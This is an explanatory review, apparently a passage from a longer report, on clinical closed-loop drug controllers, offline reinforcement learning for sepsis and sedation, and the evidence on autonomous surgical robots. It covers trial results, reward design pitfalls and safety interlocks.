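| The bed goes down and the sensor stays put | About 15 mm Hg too low | Gives too much drug | Sudden jump between readings, or comparison with an arm cuff |
| A clot or air bubble damps the signal | The wave flattens and the mean may be unreliable | Gives too much or too little | Shape of the pressure wave |
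| A nurse flushes the catheter | Jumps towards 300 mm Hg | Cuts the drug | Rejection of implausible values |
| The drug line comes loose | None, because the pressure really is falling | Raises the rate, but no drug arrives | A rising dose with no response |

A hospital needs several of these checks together. Lowering the bed shifts the whole wave without changing its shape, so software that examined only the shape would accept the reading. If the sensor drifted slowly, the reading would not jump suddenly either, and only a comparison with the cuff would reveal the error.

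When a check fails, the controller should enter its fallback state. For norepinephrine, this means holding the dose from before the fault, such as the average over the previous ten minutes, because the latest infusion rate may already reflect the bad reading. Stopping the drug would be worse, because blood pressure would soon fall. But holding the dose of a sedative could be fatal if the patient has stopped breathing. The right fallback depends on the drug, and the designer has to specify it in advance, as device standards for closed-loop control also require.

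### Randomised trials of closed-loop treatment

In anaesthesia, the controller usually tries to keep the bispectral index (BIS) near a target. The BIS is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from brain waves recorded on the forehead, and anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Closed-loop control increased the time within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and had their breathing tubes removed sooner, but they needed as much propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, as patients without it. The advantage was smaller among the 120 preschool children in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool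 children*, who spent 79.9% of the main phase of anaesthesia in range with a controller and 73.6% without one.

The evidence on blood pressure drugs is weaker because the trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled were small. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, an earlier meta-analysis by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, covered all kinds of closed-loop intravenous drugs in adults. According to the abstract on the website IVTeam, patients woke 1.3 minutes sooner after closed-loop propofol, and automation may also steady blood pressure. The evidence for most outcomes was of low or very low certainty.

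Much larger trials have tested automatic control of breathing. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on ACTiVE, a trial in seven Dutch and Swiss ICUs. The ventilator adjusted the size and rate of breaths to keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target, and adjusted pressure and oxygen to keep blood oxygen on target. It also reduced support as patients began to breathe for themselves. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, the ventilator restored the previous level of support if a patient's breathing weakened or oxygen level fell.

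The researchers analysed 1,201 patients. Patients spent a median of 16.7 of the first 28 days alive and off the ventilator with automatic control, compared with 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths by day 28 were also similar (37.2% with automatic control and 36.5% with conventional ventilation). Automatic control kept patients in safer ranges, but only 13% of patients had enough data to measure this. Severely low blood oxygen was less common with automatic control (16.0% compared with 21.1%), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

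Extremely preterm infants need a narrow range of blood oxygen, because too little can injure the brain and too much can damage the eyes. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that staff who adjust the oxygen by hand keep infants in range only 16% to 64% of the time. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 1,082 infants in 32 units to routine care with or without automatic oxygen control. Death or one of three serious complications occurred in 39% of infants with automatic control and 41% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.90 (97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24), so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The trial stopped early because recruitment was poor. Four serious software incidents occurred, apparently without harm, and the researchers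 advise testing oxygen-control algorithms before routine use.

Closed-loop insulin delivery is the furthest along and is already in everyday use at home. A pump adjusts the background dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. In a six-month American trial (Brown et al., 2019), 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either a closed loop or a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the other group. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person on the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid from a lack of insulin. In a trial of 136 inpatients with type 2 diabetes (Bally et al., 2018), glucose was in the target range 65.8% of the time with a closed loop and 41.5% of the time with conventional insulin.

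### Why a steadier reading may not help the patient

The breathing trials suggest that a controller can hold a measurement on target without improving patients' health. One possible reason is that the comparison group already received good care. In ACTiVE, both groups followed the same protocols for sedation and weaning, and staff checked at least three times a day whether each patient's breathing tube could come out. Automation might help more in a hospital with fewer staff or less expertise, but the trial provides no direct evidence of this.

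The BIS may also be only loosely related to the outcomes patients care about. Eichhorn reports that the reviewers judged closed-loop anaesthesia safer because it avoided very low BIS readings. But *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring* pooled trials with 3,166 patients and found that BIS monitoring did not clearly reduce delirium after surgery (relative risk 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.08). Holding the BIS closer to 50 may therefore not help patients either.

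Sometimes the target itself is wrong. In the NICE-SUGAR trial (2009), keeping blood sugar near normal in intensive care increased deaths, although doctors had hoped it would save lives. The trial randomised 6,104 patients, and 27.5% died with this tight control, compared with 24.9% with a looser target. Low blood sugar was far more common with tight control, so better dosing might have prevented some of the harm. In 2023 Gunst and colleagues tested tight control in 9,230 patients, using software that advised nurses on insulin doses. Severe low blood sugar was rare, but tight control still didn't shorten intensive care or reduce deaths.

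The case for automatic insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes is stronger because long-term trials have shown that lower average blood sugar reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. An increase of ten percentage points in the time spent within the target blood sugar range is therefore likely to help patients, even though a six-month trial is too short to show an effect on blindness or kidney failure.

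Automation could also be worthwhile if it frees nurses' time without making patients worse off. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond equipoise*, argue that ACTiVE and a similar trial missed this benefit because neither measured staff workload. Several of them helped run ACTiVE, so they are partly criticising their own design. They also acknowledge that automation could increase workload, since staff have to learn the system, watch it and check its decisions. A trial could settle the question fairly cheaply by counting nursing hours.

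### Learning a policy from records

A PID controller needs a single target and a measurement that responds quickly. Sepsis treatment has neither, because doctors must spend days balancing fluids against drugs that raise blood pressure, and they learn only much later whether the patient survives. Reinforcement learning can learn a policy for such problems. At each step, the policy chooses an action a, such as a dose, based on the patient's state s, which is described by measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory values. A numerical reward r scores the result.

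Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, namely the total future reward if the policy takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each recorded step from state s to a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. Suppose the reward is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if she dies, and zero at every earlier step. In some state, a moderate dose of norepinephrine has an estimated value of 40. One patient received it and, four hours later, was in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for the dose rises to 40 + 0.1 × (59.4 − 40), or about 41.9. After repeated updates over many records, the estimates for even the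 earliest decisions reflect whether patients survived.

Algorithms can learn games by trial and error, but experimenting on patients this way would be unethical, so researchers mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from records of past treatment. These algorithms favour the action with the highest estimated value, but that estimate can be unreliable when the action was rare. For example, a treatment that only three patients received may look excellent because all three happened to do well. Many offline methods therefore penalise actions that clinicians rarely took.

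### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step the policy chose one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended only on survival. They trained the policy on records of about 17,000 ICU patients and tested it on records of about 79,000 others. It tended to recommend less fluid and more of the blood pressure drugs than doctors had chosen, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

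A simpler explanation for this pattern than a superior policy is that doctors and the policy may agree more often on easy cases. If a patient has mild sepsis, both may choose no blood pressure drug and little fluid, and the patient will probably survive anyway. In 2019 Jeter and colleagues examined the policy's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned sound treatment at all.

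Festor and colleagues (2022), who included some of the original researchers, later tested the policy's safety in four clearly hazardous scenarios, such as giving no drug to a patient with very low blood pressure. In three of the four, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors had, and adding penalties for such choices to the reward reduced them further. This test also relied on past records.

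Others have kept the basic design and changed the reward. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, again used four-hour steps and 25 actions. They object that a reward based only on death treats a survivor who goes home well the same as one who leaves with severe complications. They had a language model score each patient's discharge summary from 1 to 5, then trained a reward function to give higher totals to stays with higher scores. On past records, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and similar mortality.

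Few of these policies have reached patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three had tested a policy prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on old data.

### Why old data are a poor test

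The most direct way to judge a policy from records is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what it would have done, and see how they fared. Few patients qualify. If clinicians matched the policy half the time, independently at each decision, the share of patients who followed it through 20 decisions would be

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. A database of 50,000 stays would probably not contain even one. Real matches cluster in easy cases, so a few patients may qualify, but they will be unrepresentative.

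Researchers can use partial matches by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was closer to the policy, but the result may then depend on a few patients. They can also train a second model to predict how the policy would perform. This model learns from the same records, so it can reproduce their errors.

More records would help when matches are rare, but they would not show reasons for treatment that nobody wrote down. Suppose 200 patients have identical blood pressure and laboratory values, but half look grey and mottled. The doctor sees this but does not chart it, and she gives most of those patients a higher dose. Suppose also that the higher dose helps both groups.

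| | Deaths on the higher dose | Deaths on the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Looks well | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Looks grey and mottled | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All patients, as the record shows them | 43 of 100 (43%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

An algorithm trained only on the bottom row will learn that the higher dose causes deaths, and a million such records would only strengthen that conclusion. Cameras might eventually record some of what the doctor saw, but a randomised trial avoids the problem altogether because chance decides who gets which dose.

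### A reward that leaves out survival

The reward can also be wrong. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used hourly records from 47,144 ICU stays to learn doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. For hour t of a stay of T hours, the reward was

rₜ = −w₁ · painₜ / (T × maximum pain) − w₂ · dₜ,

where dₜ is 1 in the last hour if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. One policy considered only pain (w₂ = 0). The other gave death ten times the weight of pain.

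The researchers then measured how closely doctors' actual doses matched each policy in stays not used for training. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain. But closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while agreement with the policy that counted death was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol.

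Pain scores can fall only because patients are too deeply sedated to report pain. Some patients may also have been dying already and receiving opioids for comfort, so low pain would be associated with death in their records. Training that doesn't penalize death would not discourage an algorithm from imitating their treatment.

No patient received the pain-only policy's doses, so the study does not show that the policy would kill patients. Its doses tended to match doctors' doses more closely for patients with more illnesses, who die more often whatever their sedation, while the other policy's doses tended to match less closely for those patients. These patterns could produce both correlations even if the doses had no effect on survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their results preliminary and observational, and the case for including survival in the reward doesn't depend on those results.

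Fixed rules that can veto a learned policy's doses offer only partial protection. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes sedation systems with such rules. A simple dose limit would stop a tenfold overdose, but it would probably have allowed the pain-only policy's choices, because both of the pain study's policies stayed, on average, within the range of doses that clinicians normally give.

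### How the time step changes what a policy learns

Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore often divide a patient's record into blocks of several hours and average the data in each block. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used averaged or similarly processed data.

Averaging measurements over blocks of time can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood sugar spikes at 2:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 2:24. With four-hour blocks, both events fall between midnight and 4:00. To avoid using measurements from after a decision, the usual method pairs the insulin increase with the average blood sugar from the previous block, when it was normal. The spike then appears to follow the increase, and an algorithm may learn that insulin raises blood sugar. In the records of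 12,238 ICU patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues found that more than 70% of such pairs were reversed even with one-hour blocks. Averaging also hid dangerous readings, since a very low value and a high one can average to normal.

To measure the effect on dosing, the researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal studies of insulin controllers. A moderately skilled simulated clinician treated virtual patients at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the resulting data, with either the original or regularised timing, and then had each treat new virtual patients.

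Policies trained on data with its original timing did best. Averaging the data into four-hour blocks reduced performance by up to 60%, and every policy trained on those blocks did worse than the simulated clinician. When the usual evaluation on past data used the same averaged records, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the clinician's for policies that actually matched the clinician or did worse. A research team could therefore start a human trial because of an apparent benefit that came from its own data processing.

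Keeping the original times avoids much of the problem. In the Q-learning formula, the discount γ becomes γ^Δt, where Δt is the time until the next decision, so a two-hour dose counts differently from a ten-minute one. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real nurses act sooner when a patient worsens, so the size of the loss may differ in a hospital. But the AI Clinician and many later sepsis policies use four-hour blocks, so their developers should at least repeat their analyses with finer timing.

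### Learned controllers in clinical trials

Most trials of autonomous treatment still concern insulin. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) analysed 8,532 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. Only 184, about 2%, involved semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems, and 125 of those controlled blood sugar. Another 10 concerned anaesthesia and sedation. The rest included trials of breathing support, blood pressure drugs and nerve stimulation.

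These counts are approximate because language models did most of the classification. They classified more trials under ear, nose and throat medicine than under cancer, which is hard to believe. One passage also lists only three semi-autonomous systems in endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes. The concentration in insulin is still plausible, because blood sugar is easy to measure continuously and developers have a well-established route to approval.

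Rokach considers the trial NCT07132151 the closest to full autonomy. In it, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would set the dose of ciprofol, a sedative similar to propofol, for women having surgical abortions, with no anaesthetist involved in the dosing decisions. Experienced anaesthetists would treat the comparison group. The sponsor, a company called Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, plans to enrol 167 healthy women aged 18 to 45 at eight Chinese hospitals. The main outcome is whether blood oxygen falls below 92% at any point.

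Rokach says the policy updates continuously in response to patient feedback. The public summary of the trial mentions only that the system adjusts the drug according to vital signs and depth of sedation, which a fixed policy, such as a PID controller, can also do. The difference matters for safety because a policy that kept learning during the trial could treat the last woman differently from the first. The summary also does not specify whether an anaesthetist would stay in the room, ready to take over.

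It is unclear whether the trial ever started. Syfrah (2025), a website that copies registry records, still listed it as not yet recruiting in June 2026, as did ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion (AAS-PA)* in May. The sponsor had planned to start in September 2025 and collect the main results within a month, but had not updated the record since August 2025. Although the trial is about abortion, its listed outcomes include the duration of colonoscopy, which probably came from another protocol. The same company has a similar trial of 164 patients having gastrointestinal endoscopy, which Clinical Trials Finder's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* lists as recruiting.

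Even if the abortion trial goes ahead, it will be too small to show that the system is safe without an anaesthetist. About 83 women would receive the automated sedation. If none of them had a life-threatening breathing problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 women without a single case.

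## AI in the operating room

A closed-loop pump sets only the drug rate, using one or two measurements. A robot that operates by itself has to adjust at least two instruments several times a second, based mostly on video of tissue that moves, bleeds and looks different in every patient. Most surgical AI has the easier task of analysing video from an endoscope, the thin camera used in keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, while the surgeon controls the instruments.

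### Following an operation on video

Phase recognition models estimate which stage an operation has reached. In a gallbladder removal, the stages include exposing the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, clipping and cutting them, and taking the gallbladder out. A single video frame is often ambiguous because the same instruments and tissue appear in several stages, so these models combine information from many frames. A hospital could use the estimate to predict when the room will be free. Errors would matter much more if a robot used the estimate to choose its next movement.

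Other models describe the action in finer detail. Some label each moment with an instrument, a verb and a target, such as "grasper, pull, gallbladder" (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, 2026). *SurgOnAir* (2026) generates commentary on the video in real time.

Segmentation models assign each pixel to an anatomical structure, which the software can outline or colour on the surgeon's screen. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* describes this as decision support that complements surgical expertise, and suggests that it may reduce the mental load on a tired or stressed surgeon. The software only provides information, so it has the lowest level of autonomy. But if it outlines the wrong tube and the surgeon trusts it, the surgeon may cause the same injury as a robot making the wrong cut.

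### Steering the camera

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the endoscope and tries to keep the surgeon's instruments in view. Assistants tire, their hands shake, and they sometimes misunderstand what the surgeon wants to see. The simplest robotic camera holders keep the tip of an instrument in the centre of the picture, but they follow its every twitch and can lose it when something blocks the view.

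Zhou and colleagues tried to make an endoscope's camera move according to what the surgeon is doing. Their software sorted recordings of experts' camera work into recurring strategies, and they trained a vision-language model to identify which strategy fits the live picture. For each of six kinds of movement, the model also outputs forwards, backwards or none. A conventional controller sets how far the camera moves and makes the endoscope pivot where it enters the body, so that it does not strain the abdominal wall.

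On silicone models and pig tissue, the system centred the view with 35% less error than junior surgeons and shook the picture 62% less. Junior surgeons are a fairly modest standard, and the researchers did not test the system in a living body.

Camera control is a sensible place to start because a mistake usually wastes only a few seconds, whereas scissors can cut an artery. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that US regulators had recently approved a camera system that follows an operation autonomously.

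### The scale of surgical autonomy

The usual scale of autonomy for surgical robots runs from 0 to 5. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used levels 1 to 5 to classify the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not counted | Hand-held instruments |
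| 1: robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs | 42 (86%) | Da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hand movements |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a set task that the surgeon has defined | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the individual patient and performs it under supervision | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
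| 4: high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little human involvement | 0 | None |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 | None |

Experts apply the scale inconsistently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4. They also argue that a pacemaker is effectively at level 5, since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at level 0, not level 1. A manufacturer's claim to have reached a certain level is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used. The level also does not measure risk, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, depends on the procedure.

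The more autonomous of these robots mostly follow programmed instructions. Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA filings, and those features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement. Bone suits a programmed robot because it is rigid, so a cutting path planned on a scan remains valid once the robot has matched the patient's leg to the scan. A gallbladder changes shape when an instrument pulls on it, so a robot that operates on soft tissue has to keep revising its movements.

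### From fixed rules to imitation

The best-known early attempt at autonomous surgery on soft tissue was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). Researchers first reported its stitching in 2016, and in 2022 Krieger's group described a keyhole version that joined two ends of intestine in live pigs. Its engineers wrote separate programs to track the tissue, plan the stitches and control the arm. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, STAR also needed a special endoscope and markers on the tissue that glow in near-infrared light. This approach can work very well for one task, but engineers must redo much of the work for the next.

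Imitation learning replaces most of the hand-written rules with examples. People perform the task many times while a computer records what the cameras show, oₜ, and how the instruments move, aₜ. Researchers train a policy π so that its output π(oₜ) is as close as possible to aₜ across all the recordings. The policy needs no reward or explicit model of the tissue, but it can only learn from situations in the recordings.

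Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used this method for part of a gallbladder removal on a research version of the da Vinci robot. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, consists of two models. Every three seconds, the high-level model reads the five latest frames from the endoscope and outputs three things:

- the current task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube;
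- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself;
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera.

If the flag is "yes", the low-level model receives the corrective instruction; otherwise, it receives the task. It combines that sentence with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and correct it by speaking.

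*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total. A surgical resident trained two research assistants without clinical qualifications to control the robot. The assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors just short of closing, so they could repeat each movement many times on the same tissue. They made the real cut only in the last repetition.

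SRT-H completed its tasks on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before, but with only eight cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. In a small comparison, it was 41% slower than a single expert surgeon, partly because the team ran it slowly enough that they could intervene, which they never had to do.

The robot performed only part of a gallbladder removal, though some press accounts described a complete operation. Krieger told Science Friday that gallbladder surgery has about three large parts and that the robot did the middle one, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery. The organs were outside the body, and people had already exposed the two tubes. People also loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* wrongly reports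 that the robot removed gallbladders from pig cadavers. The confusion is not entirely the journalists' fault, because ZME Science quotes Krieger as having told the *Guardian* that this was "really a full procedure".

### How errors add up over 17 tasks

The clipping and cutting consist of 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and eight returns to the starting position. If each task succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the procedure, the chance of completing all 17 is p¹⁷. That chance is 84% when p is 99% and 42% when p is 95%. To complete 99% of procedures, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.94% of its tasks.

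This explains why a robot can do very well in short demonstrations and still fail at an operation. In *SutureBot* (2025), learned policies for suturing likewise often succeeded at individual steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. The paper also notes that the tasks in SRT-H require less dexterity than suturing.

The calculation changes if the robot can notice and repair a failure. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance of completing the procedure becomes

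[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]¹⁷.

| Success at the first attempt | Procedures completed without repair | Procedures completed if the robot repairs 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 97% |
| 95% | 42% | 84% |
| 90% | 17% | 71% |

A robot that gets each task right 95% of the time and corrects four-fifths of its failures does as well as one that gets each task right 99% of the time and corrects none. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Some of those errors might have been harmless, but without the corrections SRT-H would probably have failed on many of the eight gallbladders.

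Imitation learning has to include training in recovery, because skilled people rarely let an instrument drift far from its proper path and their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the clip applier ends up 5 mm too far to the left, the images no longer resemble the ones the policy learned from, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong and to take the instrument even further from the positions in the recordings. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, caused here by the robot's own movements.

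The Johns Hopkins team therefore recorded extra demonstrations that began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp or a misaligned clip applier, and showed how to recover. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching around both tubes before the high-level model redirects it to one. Krieger said that anticipating the robot's mistakes was probably the most complex part of the work. The method is also limited, because the team can only record recoveries from mistakes it foresees.

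*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level model chose the right task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. That accuracy can be good enough while the clip applier is still open, because the model runs again three seconds later and can issue a better instruction, but a later instruction can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

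### Appendix operations on live rabbits

Training data are scarce because a robot usually has to record them. Surgeons perform most keyhole operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. Hospitals' surgical robots do record these movements, but regulations and manufacturers often restrict access to the data, as Chen, Chen and colleagues note in *SurgVIL* (2026). They instead estimated instrument movements from ordinary surgical video, with an average error of 9.5 mm for the scissors. In *Surgical WAM* (2026), Bao, Jiang and colleagues first trained a model to predict how surgical video continues, which requires no movement data. This step raised the model's average success rate on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%.

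Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put sensors on the surgeon's own instruments. Each device clips onto the part of the instrument's shaft that stays outside the body and measures the instrument's tilt, its depth and how far its jaws are open. They used these devices to record 849 demonstrations of appendix removal, 135 minutes in total, on four live rabbits. Most were rehearsals without electric current, and each animal's appendix was cut only once.

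The researchers trained a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes into a short sequence of movements. In a study released in September 2026, the policy controlled two general-purpose robot arms in operations on four other live rabbits, with a surgeon supervising. It completed three of the four operations, each time grasping and lifting the appendix and cutting it with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

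The surgeon had positioned the instruments beforehand and told the policy which phase the operation had reached. The policy needs to be told the phase because it works from only the last fifth of a second, which is too short to show whether it has already lifted the appendix. A separate model was meant to identify the phase from video. In earlier tests on dead tissue, it jumped to the final phase, cutting, after a median of 10.6 seconds. The software only allowed the phase to advance, so the model could not return to an earlier one. On the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice of phase 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among the four phases. Yee and colleagues attribute this to differences between the endoscope's pictures and the training video. The surgeon therefore selected the phase with a key, and the researchers do not claim full autonomy.

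The current could fire only if five conditions held:

- the policy's request for current exceeded a threshold;
- it made the request twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- the system was armed;
- the operator's safety interlock allowed it.

The jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples in which the policy applied current. This makes the instrument less likely to burn tissue it brushes against. But none of the five conditions tests whether the jaws are holding the right tissue. In the rabbits, that depended on the policy and the surgeon who was watching.

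Compared with SRT-H, this is stronger evidence about living tissue but weaker evidence about long sequences. It comes from four animals on a single day, and several of the researchers work for Rosota, a company in Seoul.

### When lower error went with less safe behaviour

Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs of the policy and found that offline error, a standard way of choosing between designs, was misleading. Offline error measures how far a policy's predicted movements are from the surgeon's in recordings not used for training. The researchers also gave each design 16 attempts at a closed-loop test in a simulator, in which the policy moved the instruments and responded to the results. They stopped an attempt if an instrument moved more than 10 mm from its entry point, which in an animal would strain the abdominal wall.

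In one comparison, they varied how much of a ready-made image model they retrained on the surgical recordings.

| Parts of the image model retrained | Offline error | Attempts that strained the entry point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 1 of 16 |
| Last one | 0.148 | 3 of 16 |
| Last two | 0.146 | 3 of 16 |
| Last three | 0.143 | 9 of 16 |
| Last four | 0.142 | 11 of 16 |

The error fell at every step while the policy became more dangerous. In a recording, the surgeon made all the earlier movements, so every picture shows the instruments in a sensible position and the policy never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Retraining more of the image model may have helped the policy match details of the recorded pictures while making it less reliable on unfamiliar ones. The study demonstrates the pattern but not this explanation.

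Offline error was also misleading when the sensor data was mistimed. The first version of the sensor device reported an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than its tilt. A policy trained without correcting this delay had a lower offline error than one trained with the correction (0.138 compared with 0.148), but it lifted the appendix in only 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for the corrected policy. The recordings used to measure offline error probably had the same delay, so the policy could match them closely and still move at the wrong moment.

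Counting unsafe movements alone would not have been enough either, because a robot that does nothing never strains the entry point. One large pretrained model made few unsafe movements but never closed its jaws on tissue. The researchers chose the design that most often lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on tissue without an unsafe movement, which it did in 13 of 16 attempts.

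The simulated rates poorly predict what happens on a real robot. The chosen design strained the entry point in three of 16 simulated attempts but never did so in about 18 minutes of operating on a dead rabbit. With only 16 attempts per design, small differences between designs may also be due to chance. Still, the main lesson agrees with the evidence on learned drug doses, where tests on old records also made poor policies look good. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that practice on dead tissue adds almost nothing once there are enough recordings from live animals, because that conclusion rests on offline error and other checks against recordings, not on operations.

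### Humanoid robots and human patients

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its autonomy. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had taken part in two gallbladder removals in pigs. In one operation, a robot worked alongside a human surgeon, and in the other, two robots worked together. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, as the headline of the university's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* makes clear. That puts them at level 1, with most of the robots already in hospitals. The headline of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) suggests that the robots operated by themselves, although the captions describe them as guided by surgeons.

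Each humanoid weighs about 60 pounds, compared with roughly 1,800 for a conventional surgical robot, and could fit into a small hospital or a ship. But the team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, and the operations took much longer than with existing systems. These robots helped remove whole gallbladders from living animals, which SRT-H did not, but they made none of the decisions.

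Other groups have tested robots with more autonomy on live animals. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) describes a robot in Hong Kong that trained entirely in simulation and then held back tissue and picked up gauze in live animals. *No Hands on Deck*, an overview by the patent attorney firm Mewburn Ellis, mentions an autonomous operation on a pig by Shanghai MedBot's system, which is not approved for people.

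No published study appears to have let a learned policy move surgical instruments by itself inside a human patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, also reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI. A robot for cataract surgery may come closest. Its AI identifies tissue inside the eye and helps guide the robot's arms, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. But a photograph in UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) shows a surgeon at the controls for the first human procedure.

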